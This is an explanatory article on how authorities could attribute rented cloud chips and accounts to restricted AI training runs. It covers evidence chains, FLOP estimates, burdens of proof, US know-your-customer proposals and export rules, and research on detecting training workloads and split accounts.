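# Attributing shared compute and cloud accounts to restricted AI training runs

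## What has to be proved to connect rented chips to a training run

In the regulation of artificial intelligence, attribution is the finding that particular chips or accounts were used for a particular training run controlled by a particular party. Training is the stage at which an AI model learns from data, and for the largest models it can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Many developers rent those chips over the internet from a compute provider, the company that operates them. A restricted training run is one that a law or treaty forbids, or allows only with a licence or a report. To enforce such a rule against a rented run, an authority must work out what happened on the provider's machines, under contracts that may name a third party. A finding that gets the run, the accounts or the party wrong is a false attribution.

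Rules about who may buy chips do not solve this problem. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that in the mid-2020s, US export law barred Chinese companies from buying top-end AI chips but seemed to leave them free to rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule of November 2026 now restricts such rentals too.

### How a customer rents chips

The basic unit is the node, a single computer that may hold several AI chips. Nodes linked by a fast network form a cluster, which can work on one job. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters. A customer opens an account, chooses a type and number of chips, and pays by the hour or reserves capacity for days or months.

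Several customers can share a building, and even a machine. Providers use virtualisation software to divide a physical computer into virtual ones, each with its own operating system and isolated data (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). Customers with very large training jobs generally take whole machines instead. Some rent "bare metal", where the customer runs all the software on the machine while the provider keeps control of the network.

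The account holder may not be the user. A reseller buys capacity in bulk and rents it to its own clients, so the provider has a contract only with the reseller. A parent company may have a subsidiary sign the contract while the parent's engineers use the account. Resellers, subsidiaries, shell companies and service firms that hold accounts for others are intermediaries, and most exist for ordinary commercial reasons.

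In a hypothetical case, a developer called Orlan releases a powerful model but owns too few chips to have trained it. An authority asks a compute provider which customers used large clusters in the preceding months. The provider names three accounts that were active in the same data centre for the same 100 days.

| Account | Name on the contract | Chips | Known connection to Orlan |
|---|---|---|---|
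| 1 | A foreign subsidiary of Orlan | 12,000 | Orlan owns the subsidiary |
| 2 | Pell, a reseller | 10,000 | Orlan is one of Pell's clients |
| 3 | A small software company | 8,000 | Pell pays the company's invoices |

### Four links, each of which can fail

To attribute a restricted run to Orlan, the authority has to establish four things:

1. Chips: these chips served this account.
2. Control: this party controlled the account.
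3. Workload: the work was this training run.
4. Restriction: the run was one that the law restricts.

The chips link is usually the easiest to prove, because the provider needs the same facts to send a bill. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can fake much of the identifying information they give, such as names and addresses, but can hardly alter the record of which hardware they used and for how long. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), however, argues that virtualisation obscures low-level measurements of the chips and so prevents attribution of their use. This objection is weaker when one customer has the whole machine. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes a cloud tenant, who controls only the software it runs, from an operator, who controls the machine and everything beneath the tenant's software. A tenant cannot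 easily rewrite the provider's logs, but an operator can, and it has a motive to do so if it is also the developer or the developer's close business partner.

In the example, the provider is independent, and its records prove the chips link for Accounts 1 and 3. For Account 2, they show only that Pell had 10,000 chips. The authority has to prove the chips link again for Pell's clients, using Pell's own records of which clients used the chips, if Pell kept any.

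Owning a customer is different from controlling it, although the two often go together. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers identify a customer's beneficial owners. It cites a US Treasury definition under which a beneficial owner either has substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 per cent of the ownership interests. Account 1 plainly satisfies the ownership test, but the subsidiary may have its own staff and its own research project, in which case Orlan owned the customer without directing the work. The evidence for Account 3 is weaker still. Pell would pay the invoices if Orlan were hiding behind the software company, but also if Pell had sold the company a package with billing included. Better evidence would be the login credentials of the people who launched the jobs, or a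 message telling them what to launch.

The workload must also be proved, because the same chips can train one large model, train several small ones, or serve a finished model to its users, all for the same bill. Measurements of electricity and network traffic help here. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power draw of a data centre and detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, when the operator made no attempt to hide them. This result comes from a simulation, and it shows only whether training took place, not which developer was responsible.

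Proving that the chips were used for a particular training run requires evidence that they worked together on one job and evidence of what that job produced. Heim and colleagues point out that traffic between nodes indicates that they are part of the same workload, even when nobody can classify the workload. Suppose that the chips of Accounts 1 and 2 exchanged heavy, regular traffic throughout the 100 days, and that those of Account 3 exchanged almost none with either. The chips of Accounts 1 and 2 were then very probably working on the same job, while those of Account 3 may have been preparing data for it or running a customer-service chatbot. Connecting the job on Accounts 1 and 2 to the model that Orlan released would still require something like a training log, a saved copy of the model or a witness.

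### Restrictions by developer, by size and by purpose

The reason the run is restricted determines what else has to be proved and where the proof is most likely to fail.

Some rules restrict a run because of who is behind it. The US rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mainly of this kind, since it depends on where the company using the chips, or its parent, has its headquarters. Under such a rule, the control link matters most. If Orlan is a forbidden customer, the authority must show that Orlan was the client behind Pell, but it may not need to show which model came out of Account 2.

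When a restriction is based on size, the workload link is harder to prove than control, because the authority must show that the computing went into a single run rather than many. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set this kind of threshold. It required reports on training runs above a set amount of computing, whoever the developer was. Control still matters for deciding whom to charge and for linking accounts that different companies opened.

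A training run's purpose is the hardest thing to prove. The same executive order had special reporting requirements for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, but a provider can count chips and hours without learning whether the data were protein sequences or ordinary text. Heim and colleagues conclude that verifying such details is not currently possible without directly seeing the customer's code or data, which providers by design do not inspect. Customers can state their purpose, but Egan and Heim concede that the statement is difficult to check. So when a restriction depends on purpose, an authority tends to be unable to prove that it applies, even after proving everything else. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keeps data hidden from the provider, might eventually let a customer prove one fact about a job while concealing the rest, but Heim and colleagues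 noted in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated this in commercial use.

Purpose can also exempt a run. The US rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online shop or a social network displays. A customer seeking this exemption has every reason to prove its purpose, and it has the code and data to do so. When a rule instead restricts runs because of their purpose, the customer still holds that evidence but has more reason than anyone to withhold it.

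### From chips and hours to FLOP

Rules about size need a unit. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of a run. FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar in print, measures the speed of a chip. Egan and Heim favour the total as a legal threshold because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations:

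total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × seconds of use × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always well short of 100 per cent in a large run because chips wait for data and for one another. The three accounts together have 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and utilisation is 40 per cent.

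30,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8,640,000 × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The threshold in Executive Order 14110 was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a single run across all three accounts would just have exceeded it. At 35 per cent utilisation, the total falls to 0.91 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the run is lawful. If Account 3 was doing something else, the remaining 22,000 chips yield only 0.76 × 10<sup>26</sup> at the original 40 per cent. Separately, the accounts come to about 0.41, 0.35 and 0.28 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute structuring (dividing or disguising a job so that no part reaches the threshold) would produce this pattern, but so would three unrelated customers.

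The compute estimate also depends on the peak speed assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. That figure implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per chip. At a peak of 10<sup>15</sup>, the same cluster would produce about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip's peak speed varies with its version and the number format in use, so a law that sets a threshold in FLOP should also state how to count them.

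The formula gives stronger evidence that a customer stayed under the size limit than that it exceeded it. Setting utilisation to 100 per cent, which is impossible in practice, gives an upper bound on the size of any single run on a set of chips. For Account 3 that bound is 0.69 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the software company did not exceed the limit on those chips alone.

### Who has to prove what, and how firmly

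Lawyers divide the duty to prove something into two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. An authority that accuses a company ordinarily starts with both. Once the authority has produced a substantial case, the company risks losing if it doesn't respond, but the authority still loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, unless the law shifts the burden of persuasion. A rebuttable presumption is one way to shift a burden. Once the authority has shown one fact, the decision-maker treats another as established unless the company produces enough evidence against it.

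The authority has a strong temptation to shift the burden of proof to the accused customer, because it holds so little of the evidence itself. The provider has the usage logs, Pell has the list of its clients, and Orlan has the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways a customer could answer an accusation. It could show that the chips could not have taken part in a large run, for instance because they sat in small groups with connections too slow for joint training, or it could account for enough of the chip-hours as other work. A trusted data centre might re-run part of a declared job to confirm that it took place. The software company behind Account 3 could clear itself this way if it had kept its code and data. If it had deleted them when the project ended, as many companies do, it could not prove its innocence.

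Separately, the standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a violation, so a hunch is not enough. The balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence, requires a claim to be more likely true than false. Clear and convincing evidence must make the claim highly probable. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, the strictest of these standards.

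A chain of four links makes these standards harder to meet than they look. Suppose each link is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it. Each link then meets the balance of probabilities, but the probability that all four hold is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent. For that probability to exceed 50 per cent, links of equal strength would each have to be above 84 per cent. Philosophers of law call this the conjunction problem, and it has no agreed solution. A tribunal that tests each link separately could find against Orlan even when Orlan is more likely than not to be innocent.

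Much of the evidence in this field is only good enough to open an inquiry. Heim and colleagues say that a big enough cluster, rented for long enough, "could provide grounds for a more detailed investigation". They also warn that a 5 per cent error rate in classifying workloads may be too high, given the possible consequences of a false report to a regulator. The US rule has a similar first step for chip suppliers. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier faces a red flag if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers. The supplier must resolve the red flag before going ahead, but the missing information does not prove who the customers are.

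In the example, the shared dates and Pell's payments would justify demanding the software company's records, but not a fine. For Account 1, Orlan's ownership and the steady traffic to Account 2 come much closer to proof on the balance of probabilities, at least under a rule that restricts Orlan by name.

Measures between the two are harder to classify. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider might limit a suspicious customer's computing until somebody has investigated. The authority would see this as a precaution, for which suspicion seems enough, but to the customer it may feel much like the penalty itself. If a 100-day run stops for six weeks while investigators read Pell's client list, its owner loses a great deal of money, whether or not the owner turns out to be Orlan.

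## Identity checks on cloud customers: the US proposals

A compute provider could make the control link easier to prove by identifying its customers before renting to them. US law already requires banks to identify the people behind an account, monitor its activity and report anything suspicious to the Treasury. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose similar checks for cloud customers, mainly to counter foreign hackers. In a 2023 paper, Egan and Heim applied the idea to AI training.

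### Egan and Heim's scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim wanted know-your-customer (KYC) checks only for customers whose total computing reached a threshold. They suggested an initial threshold equal to the computing used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Customers that large usually negotiate with a sales team and reserve chips in advance, so the provider would know about the order before the work began. For customers whose use grew gradually, the provider would keep a running count of chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. It would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

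The company would supply proof of incorporation, a tax number and lists of its directors and board members. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, it would also supply names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government ID number. The provider would check all this against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and look into any subletting.

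Providers would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Some of the suggested criteria are easy to look up, such as whether the customer is on the Entity List, a US list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods. Others are circumstantial, such as an owner's ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to or from that country, a request for far more computing than current leading models need, or funding from an unclear source. Customers would have to explain such funding and might lose access if they could not, which could be a problem for a legitimate start-up with a secretive investor.

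A customer could pass the threshold without carrying out any one training run of that size. Egan and Heim note that developers also run experiments, so their total use can be two to four times the compute needed for the training itself. A customer that had rented 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might have used only a quarter of it to train a model.

The threshold also encourages compute structuring, in which a customer splits its computing among accounts to keep each one below the limit. At a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, none of the three accounts in the Orlan example, at 0.41, 0.35 and 0.28 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would trigger even the 50 per cent warning. A threshold a quarter as high would catch all three. Egan and Heim expected this problem because bank customers had split transactions to stay under a $10,000 reporting limit. They wanted competing providers to share information, which US antitrust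 law may restrict, so they suggested official guidance and private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two firms identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. This would expose a customer that used one identity at two providers, but it would not link the accounts in the Orlan example, whose contracts are in three different names.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

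The department's draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), combined Trump's order on hackers with the provisions on AI training in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It covered far more customers than Egan and Heim's scheme. It applied to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers can run their own software, and it had no minimum size and included free trials.

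Each provider would write a customer identification programme. It would collect every applicant's name, address, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet) used to reach the account. It would have to verify these details only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, until it had a "reasonable belief" about who they were. The programme would also have to provide some redress for legitimate customers who failed the check and for people whose details someone else had used to open an account. Providers would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account.

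A customer accepted as American would not be verified unless it later took on a foreign owner or resold capacity to a foreigner. The checks therefore depended on using unverified information to sort Americans from foreigners. The department asked commenters whether that information would be good enough.

Its test of beneficial ownership matched the Treasury's (substantial control or a 25 per cent stake), and it defined a customer as whoever contracts for the account. For Account 1, the provider would have to trace ownership through the subsidiary to the people who own or control Orlan. If Orlan has many small shareholders, nobody reaches 25 per cent and the answer depends on "substantial control", whose meaning the department left open for comment. For Account 2, the provider would record Pell's owners but not Orlan, which is only Pell's client. For Account 3, the payment record would name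 Pell, so it would be more useful than the ownership record.

The proposal treated US resellers as providers, with the same duties. A US provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme that met the same standard, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller was not doing so. According to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, each provider would also have to describe to the department how it supervised foreign resellers. The department could demand a copy of a reseller's programme, but that document describes a procedure and does not list clients.

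Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*, the duty would cover any transaction that "results or could result" in such training, including one that did so only after the arrangements changed. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) gives the deadline as 15 calendar days. Foreign resellers would report to the US provider, which would pass the report on. A report would contain the customer's identifying details and the fact that a training run existed. Because the training would remain lawful, a customer reported by mistake would lose some confidentiality but keep its account.

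The proposal's "special measures" would let the Commerce Department ban or set conditions on cloud accounts for a named foreign person or for everyone in a named country. To act against a person, Commerce would need reasonable grounds to conclude that the person had a pattern of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering them to others who did. To act against a country, it would need reasonable grounds to conclude that the country had a significant number of such people. It would also have to consult other departments and consider the effect on legitimate business. The measure would take effect 30 days after publication. Neither kind of measure would depend on AI training. Commerce could not name a company just for training a very large model, but a country-wide measure could cover a company even if the department had no evidence against it.

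### How a provider would know

A provider would have to report a training run only if it had knowledge of it, which in export control means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability. Lawyers disagreed about how much work this required. Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), a student article in a Harvard law journal, concludes that the draft required no proactive monitoring or scanning, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* finds "significant monitoring obligations" in the same provisions. No clause ordered providers to scan anything, but in practice a provider could not safely do nothing, because the definition of knowledge included wilful avoidance of the facts and the proposed penalties covered a provider that "should know" of a reportable transaction. Providers also had to tell the department what procedures they used to identify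 foreign customers training large models, as Steptoe notes.

Providers would also have had to judge what a model could do. Lu objects that the draft tied reports to a model's capabilities without specifying who would determine them or how. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to publish technical conditions later, possibly including an amount of computing. It also asked which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model, but it suggested none itself. Such a presumption would have made the providers' task much simpler, but it would have disadvantaged foreign customers who rented large clusters for other purposes.

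Most of the other objections came from 2021, when the department received 21 comments on an earlier notice. Several commenters thought skilled attackers would get round an identity check. Others feared high costs, conflict with European privacy law, or the loss of foreign customers to providers outside the United States. In reply, the department let each provider design its own programme according to risk, dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, and offered exemptions to providers with good security practices. On privacy, it maintained that the information was either not legally protected or covered by an exception. It did not really answer the objection that skilled attackers would evade the check.

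The department's cost estimates show how little it knew about intermediaries. The annualised total ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million, largely because the number of affected firms could be anywhere from 25 to 1,837. The higher count includes every telecommunications reseller in the country. The department could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, since only the providers had that information. It estimated that identifying and verifying a customer and keeping the records would take an employee 20 minutes on average, which is enough time to compare a passport with a company register but probably not to discover that the passport holder is fronting for someone else.

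The comment period closed in April 2024. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. His 2021 order is separate and could still support identity checks on direct customers, but Lu still described the regulation as a draft in autumn 2025. The next KYC requirement for rented AI chips came through export law.

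### The KYC condition on chip exports to China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the licensing policy for certain chips bound for China and Macau. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include Nvidia's H200. Total processing performance is a US measure of speed that multiplies trillions of operations per second by their bit length. In return for case-by-case review, the exporter must account for people who might use the chips remotely.

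The exporter must obtain a description of the KYC procedures used by the company receiving the chips and submit it to the bureau. The procedures must prevent remote access by prohibited parties, including military and military-intelligence users, weapons programmes and parties on the Entity List. The exporter must also list the intended remote customers that are located in China, Macau or six other countries, including Russia and Iran, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in one of these places. If the recipient rents out computing, the exporter must also verify that it has made two promises. The first is not to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that training produces, and in effect the model itself) to an undisclosed user without the bureau's permission. The second is not to give a prohibited party remote access to an algorithm trained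 on the chips.

The condition on weights is unusual because it covers the trained model as well as the customer. A front company that rented the chips in its own name, trained a model and then gave it to a military laboratory would break the recipient's promise. Proving the breach would still require evidence that the model was trained on those chips.

Under this rule, the applicant must satisfy the bureau before anything is exported. If the certification is missing, the presumption of refusal returns. The bureau commits to checking certifications routinely by any method it thinks appropriate, but much of the evidence about customers comes from the recipient, which earns money from them. An independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must confirm the chips' performance before export, but no independent body has to confirm the customer list. The 2024 proposal required some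 redress for people who wrongly failed an identity check, but the January 2026 rule has no procedure for a remote customer that the recipient wrongly turns away.

### What an identity check proves

An identity check is good evidence of who controls an account when the documents are genuine and the customer is the one using the computing. It connects the contract to a company and the company to its owners. It may also save an innocent customer from suspicion. If the software company behind Account 3 can show that its founders own it and paid for the chips with their investors' money, the theory that it is a front for Orlan becomes much weaker.

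An identity check provides very little information about the workload, and the provider's usage records are better evidence of it. The check also does not show who controls the account, since Orlan could own the subsidiary behind Account 1 without directing its work.

The obvious way to defeat the check is to use a nominee, who holds shares in his own name on someone else's behalf. His passport is real, and the company register matches the form because the same people filled in both, so comparing the two adds almost nothing. The "substantial control" test would identify the person giving him instructions only if somebody disclosed them. Egan and Heim hoped that a US requirement for companies to report their owners to the Treasury, due to begin in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Money is harder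 to disguise at this scale, because the nominee has to explain how a company with no products could spend tens of millions of dollars on chips. The source of payment may therefore be more useful to an investigator than the register of owners.

A customer using a stolen identity can pass the check, which leads to the account being falsely attributed to a real person who has done nothing. This is probably harder for someone negotiating for a large cluster with a sales team than for someone opening many small accounts. Lu mentions another method, buying access to accounts that have already passed verification. In that case, the provider's record was accurate when it was made. The 2024 proposal required checks on any new beneficial owner added to an account, but a person who quietly sells a password does not report the buyer to the provider. Login addresses might reveal the change if the buyer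 has not disguised them.

When cloud access is resold, each company in the chain can know its own customer while none knows the whole chain. Suppose that Pell had rented the chips of Account 2 to a second reseller, which had rented them to Orlan. The provider would have verified Pell, and Pell would have verified the second reseller. In the 2024 preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account at a US provider, so it is unclear whether the second reseller, as Pell's customer, would have had to check anybody. The bureau also complained that foreign resellers might not track their customers' identities, and that this hindered investigators who came with a legal demand. It proposed that the resellers keep these records, which would let an honest reseller name its customer, but a complicit one would have false records that looked just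 as good.

### Which records the government can obtain

Identity checks help an authority only if it can obtain the results. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but under the "third-party doctrine" it generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a business. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the telephone numbers a caller had dialled. Lu argues by analogy that account details, payment records and logs of computing use are probably unprotected too, because providers keep them for ordinary business reasons.

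Code and training data are a different matter, especially if the customer has encrypted them. Lu thinks customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy, although the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption creates no such right, any more than writing in a foreign language does. Courts also disagree about whether accepting a provider's terms of service amounts to consent to a search. None of the cases Lu discusses concerned AI training, and a foreign company with no presence in the United States may have a weaker constitutional claim than an American one.

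The Fourth Amendment may also apply to a provider's own searches. If the law compels a provider to search its customers' files, a court may treat it as an agent of the government. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court found that Google was not such an agent when it scanned for images of child abuse, because the law required it to report known images but not to look for them. Lu concludes that the 2024 draft would not make providers government agents, for the same reason. Requiring providers to look inside customers' jobs would address the complaint that they cannot know who is training what, but it would also make the evidence easier to challenge.

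The First Amendment limits what the government can make a provider say. Courts usually allow laws that require companies to disclose plain business facts, so Lu expects them to uphold a duty to report names, payments and chip-hours. A duty to give an opinion on whether a customer's model could assist cyberattacks would face a stricter test. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write software that defeats its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. The best-known dispute of this kind, between Apple and the FBI in 2016, ended without a ruling because the FBI got into the iPhone without Apple's help.

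For Account 3, an authority could probably obtain the invoices Pell paid and the addresses people logged in from. It would probably need a warrant to read the code, and if only the software company holds the encryption keys, a warrant served on the provider would yield only encrypted data.

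## Recognising a training run and joining split accounts

An identity check can connect an account to a company, but it can't show whether the company is training a restricted model, serving a finished one or forecasting the weather. To find out, an authority depends mostly on the usage records that compute providers keep for billing and maintenance. It may also need to know whether chips under separate accounts were used for the same run, because a developer can split a run across accounts to keep each one below a legal limit, a practice called compute structuring. Researchers have tested software that recognises training, but only at a small scale, and the most detailed proposal for joining accounts is supported by argument rather than experiment.

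### What a provider can see without reading code or data

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers already hold several kinds of technical record, none of which contains the customer's code or data.

| Record | Examples | Who collects it | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Every provider | The most computing the customer could have done |
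| Cluster | Electricity use, traffic between nodes | Providers generally, for maintenance | Which machines worked together |
| Node | How busy each chip and its memory were | Some providers | What kind of work the chips did |

Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to stand out from other work by using tens of thousands of chips, keeping them busy at a fairly constant level, producing regular patterns of traffic between them, and exchanging little data with the internet. A public chatbot could use as many chips, but its workload would rise and fall with demand over the day, and it would constantly exchange data with the outside. Early experiments and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) are harder to identify because both look like training on a smaller scale. Enforcing a law that counts them towards a size limit requires records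 of much smaller jobs than enforcing one that counts only the main run.

The same records help measure a job's size. Billing records set an upper bound, as they did for Account 3 in the Orlan example. A provider can narrow the estimate using counters on the chips that record how many instructions have been carried out, although reading them may require the manufacturer's software. Electricity use is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the computing done. Even an exact count of operations would be only an upper bound on the size of a training run, since the provider cannot tell how many of those operations contributed to the final model.

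Heim and colleagues suggest combining the provider's records with a declaration from the customer. A customer that rents enough chips for a very large run would declare its intended use, and the provider would compare this with its software's classification of the work. Staff would follow up if the classification was uncertain. A mismatch is better evidence than the classification alone, because the customer then has something specific to explain, such as why work it declared as weather forecasting looks like AI training. But honest customers change their plans, so a fair scheme would let them update a declaration before anyone treated it as false.

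### How accurately software recognises training

The best-known test data come from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released usage records for 3,430 neural network training jobs that they had run and labelled themselves. The records covered how busy each chip was, its memory use, its temperature and its power draw. The task was to write software that could identify, from about a minute of this data, which of 26 network designs a job was training.

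The best program was right 93 per cent of the time when given a minute of measurements from the middle of the job, compared with about 4 per cent for blind guessing. Given the first minute, no program did better than about 83 per cent, perhaps because every job begins by loading data. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) reached 95 per cent on the same jobs in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*. They divided each job's whole record into 100 or 1,000 windows and gave the software the average, or the variability, of each measurement in each window.

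Every labelled job was AI training, so the software never had to tell training from anything else. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, therefore misdescribes the 95 per cent figure as accuracy "in identifying AI training". The software's ability to recognise network designs might help an authority show that two accounts were training the same kind of model, but this would be weak evidence that the accounts were linked if most large developers use similar designs.

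The test may also have been easier than it looks. The 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 chip records, because many jobs used several chips. Weiss and colleagues appear to have split these records at random into training and test sets, without keeping each job's records together. If so, many test records came from jobs that also had records in the training set. Heim and colleagues add that researchers who run their own jobs use more uniform software and data than a provider's paying customers would. The cluster also had only 448 V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, whereas Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use 60,000 H100s.

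*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, from June 2026, comes much closer to the question an authority would ask. It reports 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference (using a finished model) and 185 of other work, such as physics simulations and video processing. Software read nine measurements from each chip once a second and classified each half-minute of readings with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed about 1.1 per cent of the training and mistook 3.06 per cent of the other work for training. The researchers kept each run's data together, so the software could not recognise a job it had already seen.

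These errors probably don't fall at random. If they did, they would matter less, because a provider could go by the majority of the 288,000 half-minutes in a 100-day job. But software that misreads a certain kind of simulation will tend to misread it every time, so a customer who runs that simulation for 100 days would appear to be training a model throughout. The provider can make the software more cautious about flagging training, but it then misses more real training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training* expects a regulator hunting for secret runs to accept more false alarms than a provider would. If a penalty depended on the result, the law would have to specify who decides how cautious the software is.

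All this work used about 117 chip-hours, on machines with at most eight chips. The 8,000 chips in Account 3 could do the same amount of computing in under a minute. The list of training runs also has no category for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. This method alternates between running the model and updating it, so its records may look like a mixture of inference and training.

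In June 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, published a report on detecting large training runs. It uses game theory to model how a monitor and a developer act when each anticipates what the other will do. According to Ansari, the report identifies the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations as another sign of AI work. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and they make up most of a neural network's computation. A high share would help to distinguish AI from video processing, but not training from inference, since both consist largely of these operations.

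Ansari also cites RAND's example of BLOOM, an open language model that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or 150 kilowatts on average. At their rated maximum of 700 watts each, 60,000 H100s would draw 42 megawatts, about 280 times as much. That load would be easy to detect with an electricity meter, but the reading could not show whether the chips were training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. The 1 per cent rate that Kimpson, Baker and Graham reported comes from a simulated data centre.

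### Five assumptions about providers and developers

Software that recognises training on one account cannot, by itself, show that a developer has divided a run among several. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect this with records that they mostly hold already. They make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training, meaning the training of the most advanced models of the day.
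2. Providers can record the key measurements for every job without invading the customer's privacy.
3. Providers can identify their customers through a KYC scheme.
4. Providers can tell one another, or a central authority, about large jobs and who ran them.
5. Developers want a new model within a reasonable time. A typical run takes about 100 days, and the longest a developer would accept is around 18 months.

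The assumption about identity is optimistic, because nominees and resellers can obscure the real customer in a provider's records. Reporting to a central authority hardly exists yet, and Seferis and Fist regard the obstacles as more political than technical. They also do not discuss resellers. Even if fewer than ten companies own suitable clusters, many more may act as intermediaries between those companies and the people using the chips.

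The assumption about time determines what counts as success. Seferis and Fist would consider a rule "effectively safe" if it forced a developer to spread a secret run over three years or more, because the state of the art would have moved on by then, even though secret training would still be possible. This standard makes sense when a law restricts runs by size to keep watch on the most advanced models, but less sense when a law restricts them by developer, because if Orlan is a forbidden customer, its training run is illegal even if it takes four years.

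### Labelling each job

Seferis and Fist first sort every job into one of three categories. The provider asks the customer whether the job is training, and accepts a yes. Otherwise it compares three figures with thresholds: the total number of operations the job could perform, the number per second, and the speed of the network between nodes.

| Result | Label |
|---|---|
| The customer declares training | Training |
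| All three figures reach their thresholds | Training |
| One or two figures reach their thresholds | Potentially training |
| No figure reaches its threshold | Non-training |

The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal limit, because several small jobs may add up to a large one. For a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup>, which about 120 H100s running at peak speed would reach in 100 days.

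These labels describe what the chips could do, which may differ from what they did. A company that serves a chatbot from a large, well-connected cluster can exceed all three thresholds, and the provider would then label its job "training" even if the company had never trained a model. It is harder to mislabel a training job as something else because, as Seferis and Fist point out, a customer can add irrelevant activity to the job but cannot remove the computing that the training needs.

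*Detecting Hidden ML Training* argues that the whole approach depends on each provider's ability to classify its own jobs reliably. This is true if the aim is to avoid accusing innocent customers. The labelling method would still catch large training jobs without reliable classification, but only because it flags almost every large job. A provider could improve on this method by using the thresholds to find large jobs and then running classification software on them. If the 3 per cent error rate held in real data centres, this would clear most customers that weren't training anything.

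### Adding up the jobs

The second algorithm takes one customer's identity and a list of that customer's jobs. It works as follows:

1. Select the jobs that could be training.
2. Find jobs that ran one after another and add up their operations.
3. Find jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and add up their operations.
4. Do the same for combinations of sequential and simultaneous jobs.
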